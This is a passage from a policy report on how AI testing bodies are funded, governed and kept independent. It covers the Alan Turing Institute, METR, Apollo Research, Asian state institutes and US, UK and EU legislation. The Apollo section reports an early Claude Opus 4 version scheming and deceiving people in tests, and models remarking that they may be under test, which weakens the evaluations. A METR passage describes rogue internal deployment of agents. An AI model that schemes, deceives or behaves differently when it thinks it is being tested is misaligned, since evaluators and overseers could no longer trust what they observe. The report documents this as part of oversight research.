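Someone would also have to follow up on an alert. The Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At three people per test, checking one suspect model for four kinds of risk would occupy a third of the unit for six weeks. A good alert could help the unit decide which model to test first, but three alerts in the same month would occupy the whole unit.

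## Do research institutes outside government do better?

To keep ministers from interfering with its testers, a government can pay an outside institute, rely on independent evaluators, or place a state institute inside a university or laboratory. Britain has a national research institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute. Non-profits such as METR test many of the same models as Britain's AI Security Institute, and Canada, Singapore and South Korea rely on research organisations for some or all of their state institutes' work. These bodies are further removed from ministers than a taskforce in a prime minister's office, but many of them still depend on government money or on companies' permission to test their models.

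### The Alan Turing Institute

On paper, no minister can give the Alan Turing Institute an order. David Cameron's government set it up in 2015 as a centre for data science, and it added AI to its remit two years later, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. It is a charity whose members are a public research council and five universities. Its trustees set the strategy, approve the budget and choose the chief executive, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). Each member may have one trustee on the board, but independent trustees must at least equal these in number, and the independent chair has the casting vote.

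The Alan Turing Institute also has a different job from the AI Security Institute. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, said in a written answer in July 2025 that the AI Security Institute studies the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them, while the Turing does research, helps train people and informs public discussion (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

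| | Alan Turing Institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Charity and company | Part of the government |
| Who sets its direction | Trustees | Ministers |
| Yearly money | £49.0 million income in 2024/25 | £66 million budget in 2025/26 |
| Longer-term award | £100 million core grant over five years from April 2024 | £240 million over four years from April 2026 |
| Staff | More than 400 employees in August 2025 | Over 100 technical staff |

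The Turing's board can't easily refuse the government, because the institute relies on it for most of its income and has small reserves. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* lists £24.2 million in government grants and £12.9 million in government contracts for 2024/25, together 76% of the institute's income. The Turing spent £9.2 million more than it received that year, and had £11.1 million in reserve after setting aside money for its commitments. The trustees calculated that £9.2 million would cover six months of operating costs, so the reserve would have lasted about seven months without new income.

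#### The dispute with ministers

The Turing had problems well before ministers stepped in. Reviewers had concluded that any future core funding should depend on changes to its governance, strategy and financial planning (Research Live, 2024). The Turing then reviewed more than 100 research projects and closed, completed or spun out 78 of them. At the end of 2024, 93 employees signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in its leaders.

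In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. The trustees' strategy had given health and the environment equal standing with defence. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reports that Kyle acknowledged the Turing's independence but pointed to "its current reliance on public funding". He wanted executives with a relevant background, promised to place more defence and security staff inside the institute, and warned that the government might review its long-term funding the following year.

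Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed in August to do more defence work and set up a working group of officials and Turing staff, according to The Stack. Some employees complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reported Gurr's reply that defence should not be the "sole focus". But managers seem to have been unsure how much other work could continue. They reportedly told staff that health and environment work might continue with other funding, then said that the institute had to focus on the government's priorities (Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*). Innes announced her departure within two months of Kyle's letter.

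Ministers continued to call the Turing independent. On 16 September Lord Vallance, then a minister, said the institute was responsible for dealing with its own staff's complaints because it was independent (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025)). Two days later, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, he said the government was working with the institute and its funder to deliver Kyle's vision. The two statements were legally consistent, but in practice the government was choosing the institute's direction while the trustees remained responsible for the consequences.

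It was reasonable for Kyle to ask questions, since taxpayers provided most of the Turing's money and its own leaders thought it had taken on too many projects. An independent review for the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) later recognised the institute's scientific excellence but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. Poor value for money is a good reason to demand better management, but it doesn't explain why an institute should do less research on hearts and weather and more on defence, which was a political choice.

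Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reported that Kyle also wanted the reforms to make the Turing less dependent on government funding from 2026/27. That aim is hard to reconcile with the new focus on defence, because the main customers for defence research are governments. The Turing could replace a grant with defence contracts and still have no more freedom to choose its research questions.

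#### Where the Turing stands now

The UKRI panel recommended that the Alan Turing Institute adopt a single mission built around national resilience, security and defence. It also recommended bringing back outside scientific advice and giving important partners seats on the board. George Williamson, a former head of a unit that builds devices for British spies, became chief executive in 2026 and made "national resilience" the main focus (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He proposed that the Turing build small, nationally owned models because Britain might lose access to foreign ones. On 30 November 2026, a midterm review reported "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*).

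By the four measures of effectiveness, the Turing has plenty of researchers but no record of testing unreleased frontier models comparable to the British institute's. Its science is often good. In 2025, for example, a team spent six weeks on a government commission to find out how small a model could be and still reason well about a difficult task. They built one that runs on a laptop and, the Turing says, answers health queries about as well as the best large models. Such a model is useful to a hospital that wants to keep its data private, but ministers could not use this work to judge the dangers of OpenAI's next model.

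The Alan Turing Institute's effect on decisions about AI safety is harder to find. Critics cited by UnHerd (2025) complained that the Turing had failed to prepare the government for major technological developments. The government's decision to create a separate taskforce in 2023, after funding the Turing for eight years, is consistent with that complaint. But the taskforce had one urgent job and the Turing had a hundred projects, so the taskforce was always likely to move faster.

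The Alan Turing Institute has survived, and its yearly core grant is due to rise from £18 million to £22 million by 2028/29, but its original mix of research has fared less well. The institute's constitution as a charity protected the organisation more than it protected the trustees' choice of what to study.

### METR and Apollo Research

METR, an American non-profit, worked with the British taskforce in 2023 under its former name, ARC Evals. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy team. The number of technical staff is close to the 20 at the $10 million body in the earlier worked example. METR can do more on its chosen subject with a team of that size because it has none of the American centre's other duties.

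Donors provide most of METR's money. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED, gave it about $17 million in 2024. Other supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the British institute. A contract with the European Commission's AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

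Philanthropists can also fund work on a larger scale than the American centre's. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*, more than twice the centre's $10 million a year. But a donor who provides most of an organisation's budget could redirect its work much as Kyle redirected the Turing's. METR is better protected because it has many supporters, provided that no single one supplies too much of its funding.

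#### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known finding is about how quickly AI agents are improving. Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is roughly 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls *h* the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

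In 2025 METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, according to its fundraising page, *METR*. At that rate, if today's model could do one-hour tasks half the time, a model two years later could do nearly 11-hour tasks half the time. The tasks are tidier than most real jobs, and a 50% success rate would be far too low for many uses. Still, the measure gives a minister a much clearer idea of progress than a score on a science test.

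Governments have used the idea. The British institute published a similar measure for hacking tasks in December 2025 and found that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. METR also designed an early version of the safety policies in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Many developers have since adopted such policies. Governments were also asking companies for such promises by 2024, so METR can't take all the credit, but few government testers could claim as large an effect.

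METR has also begun to assess risks inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its first Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Why donate?* describes as a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment risk". This is the danger that AI agents might start running inside a company without its permission or oversight. Testing before public release may come too late to catch this, because companies use their agents internally first.

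#### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, a London organisation with roughly 20 staff in 2025, specialises in testing AI models for deception. Its work on Claude Opus 4 is one of the clearest examples of an outside tester influencing a release. In spring 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of the model. It schemed and deceived people so often in Apollo's tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic continued training the model and released a later version that May. It published Apollo's advice and said it had largely fixed the problem.

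This is nearly an example of a tester's finding delaying a launch, although Anthropic had seen some of the same behaviour itself and might have kept training the model anyway.

Apollo also worked with OpenAI on a remedy, published in September 2025. They trained two models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert rule-breaking across a set of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Apollo found evidence that this awareness explained part of the improvement, so the real gain was probably smaller.

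### Depending on developers' goodwill

Like the British institute, METR and Apollo cannot make a company hand over a model, but they sometimes get more access than the institute does. For example, OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning during an evaluation in August 2025, whereas the British institute could not read it in its own sabotage tests.

However, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report before publication, because the company had shared sensitive information. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not accepted one like it for its other published reports. Disclosing the condition is much better than keeping it secret, because readers can allow for it, but they still can't know what METR would have written without it.

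METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a post about its funding that several companies also gave it free access to their models, for general research as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew this access after a harsh report, METR could pay to use the public version of the model, but it would lose early access to the next one.

Developers also control how much time outside evaluators have to test a model. Anthropic first gave Apollo a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and released the model on 5 February. Apollo noticed frequent remarks in the model's output that it was being tested. It decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's real behaviour without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. That was the honest choice, but Anthropic could still release the model without an assessment from Apollo.

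If a company is uncooperative, a government body can ask a minister to call the chief executive, while an outside evaluator can only complain in public. The threat of a public complaint is stronger if the evaluator has published reports on the company's earlier models, because outsiders will notice when the next report is missing.

### State institutes inside research organisations

Canada, Singapore and South Korea have tried to combine official backing with an academic setting. The Canadian government announced its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a research charity, runs a C$27 million programme of academic work for it, while the National Research Council, a government agency, does research on the government's priorities. Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government had set up with S$50 million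 in 2022, as its institute. South Korea put its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory.

| Country | Host | Examples of work | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | CIFAR, for the academic programme | Grants for research on subjects such as AI-generated evidence in court and bias against dialects | None made public |
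| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Joint tests of models in several languages and of AI agents | None made public |
| South Korea | ETRI | Joint tests abroad; help with a government assessment of a model from the Korean company Kakao | None made public |

The three institutes have published no pre-release tests, though they may have run some that a company asked them to keep secret. Their best-known work uses models that were already available. This is to be expected, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese and have less reason to send an unreleased model to a university in Singapore than to a body that works for the White House or a British prime minister.

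Singapore led a joint exercise, with results published in June 2025, that shows what such institutes can add. Testers from countries including Japan, Canada, South Korea, Kenya and Britain gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts covered ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, and five kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and help with crime. Both another AI model and people who knew the languages checked the answers.

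The models' safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, and the AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human ones. An American company might never have found the AI judge's mistakes, because it would need Telugu speakers to notice them. The exercise needed no company's permission and no secret information, so a university could run it as well as a ministry could.

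A university or laboratory that hosts an institute employs its researchers, and can protect their freedom to publish and help them find colleagues in other subjects. It is less able to protect the institute's budget, which still comes mostly from the government in all three countries. The Turing's trustees had more formal control than many hosts would have over a state programme, but they still gave way to the government.

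### Secrets, criticism and pay

Outside institutes struggle most with work that requires secret information, such as testing for chemical weapons risks, but some get help from the state. The Turing's trading company took in £14.4 million in 2024/25, including income from the defence and security partnership, and the institute is a founding member of a joint laboratory with the government on AI security. Researchers who do such work usually accept limits on what they can publish, so an institute that gains access to secret information usually gives up some of the freedom that distinguishes it from a government body.

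A charity also can't sign an agreement on behalf of the state or ask an allied government to share intelligence. Many charities brief ministers, but a minister may be unwilling to tell an outsider about the intelligence behind a question or admit that a policy is failing. Ministers can discuss these things more easily with officials. The British institute's directors could tell the Prime Minister what worried them and continue the discussion in private after he published their letter.

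Outside bodies are freer to publish and to criticise governments. American officials paused the American centre's public reports in June 2026, but they could not order METR to pause its own. However, METR's agreement with OpenAI over GPT-5 gave the company similar power over one report. Favourable findings therefore deserve as much caution when a developer has approved them as when officials have filtered them.

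METR might also hesitate to criticise the British institute or the European AI Office, since both give it money. This is less of a problem than it was for the Turing, because METR has many other donors. When METR assesses companies, its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't avoid, but there is no equally simple safeguard against it withholding criticism of a funder.

Institutes outside government can pay more than a government, but they don't always do so. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff, because its reviewers must understand increasingly complicated safety arguments. A charity can match an offer without the Treasury's permission if its donors are willing to fund it. The Turing advertised a post for a "distinguished scientist" at £96,000 to £115,000 in October 2026 (Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language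 Modelling*). The year before, the British government's institute had used its pay exemption to offer up to £145,000 for an engineer.

A state body therefore has the advantage in testing models against secret threats and persuading other parts of government to act. Outside institutes are better placed to publish unwelcome findings about a government's own policy and to work for years on a question that no minister has asked. For ordinary tests of a willing company's model, the team's quality and access probably matter more than whether it belongs to the state.

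### Can anyone compare the results?

Publication counts would not show which arrangement works best. The Turing could publish a hundred good papers on weather and heart disease without affecting the safety of any frontier model, while Apollo's advice on one such model, Claude Opus 4, took up a few pages. Counting tests is little better, because one long study can require more work than ten quick ones.

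Tracking what developers do about particular findings, as the NTSB does with its recommendations, would be more useful. Even then, an evaluator that made easy recommendations would look more successful than one that asked companies to delay launches.

Joint work makes it hard to divide the credit. METR now measures time horizons with Inspect, the free program that the British institute built. The British institute helps fund METR and has published a measure much like METR's. In the language tests, Singapore led the project, but speakers from other countries found many of the problems. If a developer improved its safeguards in Kiswahili as a result, both Singapore and Kenya could fairly claim some of the credit.

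If Britain spent less on its own institute, METR could lose one of its funders and the people who maintain the software it uses. A minister who saw METR's name on an important finding might overlook this and conclude that Britain could make the cut and rely on charities.

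## Can a law protect the budget and the independence?

Ministers created the British institute without an act of Parliament, and they could close it without one. No law established the American centre either, and its name and mission statement changed under President Trump, as MeriTalk noted. A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it or sets its duties or powers. A statutory footing would remove some of these decisions from ministers' control, but it would do less to protect the budget.

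### What a law can fix

A law can require the government to have a testing body, so that closing it takes a vote. It can set out who appoints the head and who may dismiss them, and when. It can also give the body a duty to publish, a right to see models, and a way to report to the legislature without going through a minister.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, a small body that makes the official economic forecasts, has several of these protections. Under a 2011 act, it must publish at least two forecasts a year, and the Chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair. The act did not stop Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng from announcing large tax cuts in September 2022 without a forecast, although the office had offered him one. But investors noticed the omission, and in 2024 Parliament let the office publish its own assessment if ministers try this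 again. A law on AI testing could similarly let testers publish their findings without asking permission if a minister bought a model for hospitals before they had reported on it.

The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the heads of independent agencies made it harder to protect the head of a US taskforce from dismissal. But the centre's director is more junior than an agency head, and courts have sometimes let Congress protect such officials, so a clause limiting the director's dismissal might survive a court challenge.

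Congress could also require the government to give notice and reasons before dismissing someone. It already does this for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside departments. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

### Authorised money and appropriated money

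Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An authorising law sets up the programme and states how much Congress may provide for it. A separate appropriations law, normally passed each year, allows the government to spend the money. The amount appropriated can be much smaller than the amount authorised. For example, Congress authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024 but appropriated about $9.1 billion, or 58% of that amount.

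Congress can also appropriate money for a body that no law has authorised. It did so for the American centre, which received up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. Jay Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Even if the bill passed, Congress could legally keep appropriating $10 million a year, half the authorised amount.

A law can spare a body the yearly vote on its budget by giving it its own source of money, but the body's head or a new law can still reduce that money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who wanted to shrink the bureau, declined to request its next payment. That July, Congress cut the limit by almost half.

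A law could also fund the taskforce through company fees. If the five companies with testing agreements split a $20 million annual bill equally, each would pay $4 million, which they could easily afford. The law would have to make the fees compulsory and independent of the test results. Otherwise, a company could punish an unwelcome result by withholding payment.

### Would Obernolte's bill have helped in 2026?

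The House Science Committee approved the bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, 29 to 0 in June 2026. The table compares the centre's problems that year with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which Obernolte offered just before the vote.

| Problem | What the bill would change |
|---|---|
| The White House removed a director after four days | Nothing; the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, and no clause limits dismissal |
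| The centre has had no permanent director since July | The Secretary must appoint one within three months of the law taking effect, but later vacancies have no deadline |
| Officials halted its public reports | The director "may" publish evaluations but has no duty to |
| It had little say in decisions about Anthropic's models | The director joins White House discussions of AI policy and can write directly to the National Security Council |
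| Companies can refuse to be tested | Nothing; testing stays voluntary |
| It has about $10 million a year | Congress may appropriate up to $20 million |

The bill would therefore mainly improve the centre's access to decision-makers. It would do little for the centre's independence, since a director who published an unwelcome report could still lose the job the next day. The Commerce Secretary would send Congress a yearly report on the centre's budget and staff shortages, but a director who thought the Secretary was underfunding the centre would have no separate right to tell Congress.

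The bill's protection is also temporary, because the law would expire after five years. If it took effect in early 2027, it would expire in early 2032, before the last year of authorised funding ended.

The committee gave the centre more work without more money. According to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting, members added duties on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research. But Obernolte withdrew his amendments to raise the budget to $100 million and to lift a limit on expert hires. The chairman, Brian Babin, said funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments", but he did not want to endanger the bill's progress (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

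The limit on experts might matter as much as the money. The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 people outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. In this report's worked example, 15 technical staff could run about 18 tests a year, while a $10 million body with 20 could run 24. The centre could hire other researchers under ordinary rules, but it might struggle to attract them.

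Earlier in June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft also allowed salaries above the usual government limits. But it was much more controversial because it would have overridden many state AI laws. The smaller bill passed its committee unanimously, partly because it proposed so little.

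Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Three stronger bills

Three other proposals would give the government power over developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December, when none had become law.

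| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | What the government could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Trahan has revised the July bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse to approve a model for release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Set safety standards and block models | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |

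All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, so the evaluators or the people who oversee them would still answer to a member of the president's cabinet. In the July version of the first bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the regulator's head. Most officials of that rank need Senate approval, which lets senators question them about their independence.

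Hashim and colleagues give no budgets for the three proposals, but the SAFE AI Act would need a large public one. Placing ten evaluators in each of the five companies that have testing agreements, at $250,000 a year each, would cost the government $12.5 million a year for staff alone, which is more than the American centre's whole allocation.

Independent organisations would cost taxpayers less, but a company could choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require each organisation to get a government licence by showing that it was independent of the AI industry. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer ignored. This would give evaluators a strong reason to report problems. But the department would still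 need enough experts to tell good evaluators from poor ones, so it couldn't save all of the cost.

A right of access to models is little use without the staff to test them. If a law made testing compulsory but let companies release a model whenever the centre missed its deadline, a small staff would leave many models untested. With $20 million, divided as in the worked example, the centre would have about 40 technical staff and could finish four tests in 30 days. If three companies each submitted a model in the same month, and the law required tests for four kinds of risk, the centre would have to run 12 tests. It would finish only four, and the companies could then legally release all three models.

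Congress could instead choose a host department with more of the right staff. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of the most powerful models at the Energy Department before they could go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has secure buildings and scientists with security clearance. But it is no more independent of the president than the Commerce Department is.

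### Britain's delayed bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary promises binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government had not introduced such a law by the end of 2026.

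In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, and in October a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would gain binding regulatory functions. The ministers Feryal Clark and Lloyd of Effra didn't say yes or no, and gave the government's usual answer about relying on existing regulators. Relying on them makes sense for a program that helps a bank assess loans, because a financial regulator already watches the bank, but it doesn't address a frontier model that becomes dangerous inside the developer's own laboratory, before any bank or hospital has used it.

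In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Burnham indicated at the end of November that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He has a reasonable case for that order, since most frontier developers are foreign and might delay releasing their products in Britain if it regulated alone.

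But the institute's own legal position doesn't depend on other countries. Parliament could pass a short act that established the institute, required it to publish and gave MPs a say in who leads it, without placing any duty on companies. Burnham's successor would then need another vote to close the institute. A government with a large majority would probably win that vote, but it would have to explain itself in public first. The act would not secure the budget, because Parliament almost always approves the spending that ministers propose.

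### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office has far more legal power than the British institute or the American centre. Its parent body, the European Commission, can test models, restrict them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law doesn't make the office independent. The office is part of the Commission department that promotes Europe's digital industry, and the Commission decides on fines while also trying to attract investment in AI and negotiating trade with the United States. The EU could have chosen otherwise, as it did in its privacy law, which requires data protection authorities to be completely independent of their governments.

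The AI Office's powers were only four months old in December 2026, so it is too early to judge how well it uses them. Before it can impose a fine, the Commission has to gather evidence, set out its preliminary findings and let the company reply. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the platform X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. At that speed, a case opened under the AI Act in August 2026 would not lead to a fine until the summer of 2028, so a lack of fines before then would not show that the office was weak. How quickly companies answer its requests for access would be a better early measure, but outsiders rarely see those requests.

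The office may also have some influence without formally using its powers. In 2025 most of the large American developers signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply with the law. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it.

### The case against a law

A law takes time to pass and take effect. In September 2024, the House Science Committee approved an earlier bill by Obernolte to authorise the American body, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already approved its own version, as FedScoop reported. Neither became law, and 21 months later the House committee voted on the idea again. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act now, most of its measures would not apply for 18 months, by which time a model released today would be out of date.

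However, voluntary testing can continue while legislators argue, and the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Laws are also slow to change, which protects a body once it is established by statute. Politicians' views on AI have changed quickly. In 2023 OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models, but the federal government later opposed states' attempts to regulate them, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Without a statute, a testing body would need ministers' continued support through each of these changes.

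Legislators may also give the body the wrong job. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations today, and better methods halve that amount every year. Two years later, a company could train a model with the same ability using 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and the law would not cover it.

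The bill's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar gap, because it covers only harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model that helped criminals commit 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each would cause $2 billion in damage without meeting the definition.

Congress can avoid some of this by writing the body's independence into law and leaving the list of dangers to experts. Obernolte's bill for the American centre would do part of this by letting officials define which systems it covers and update the definition. But a body that can choose its own tasks can take on too many, so Congress would still have to check its workload against its budget.

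A weak law could leave the public worse off than no law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft Anthropic had circulated in Congress could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today and discourage Congress from passing stronger rules later. Representative Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), and its sponsors have tried to avoid the problem Bullock described by letting states adopt stricter rules.

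Legal duties could damage testers' relationship with companies, and this is the objection that should worry testers most. Developers now lend the American centre models with the safeguards removed. If a finding could lead to a fine or a lawsuit, developers' lawyers might check every request and hand over only what the law requires. The SAFE AI Act would increase that risk by making developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

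One answer is to separate the people who investigate from those who punish. American law does this for the transport safety board by barring the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Companies can therefore help its investigators with less fear of the consequences.

Obernolte's bill goes much further. The centre could not publish a company's information without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This would encourage companies to be open with the centre, but a developer that discovered a danger in its own model might also hand over the evidence early so that regulators could not use it. Congress could prevent this by protecting what a company tells the centre while letting regulators obtain the same facts directly from the company.
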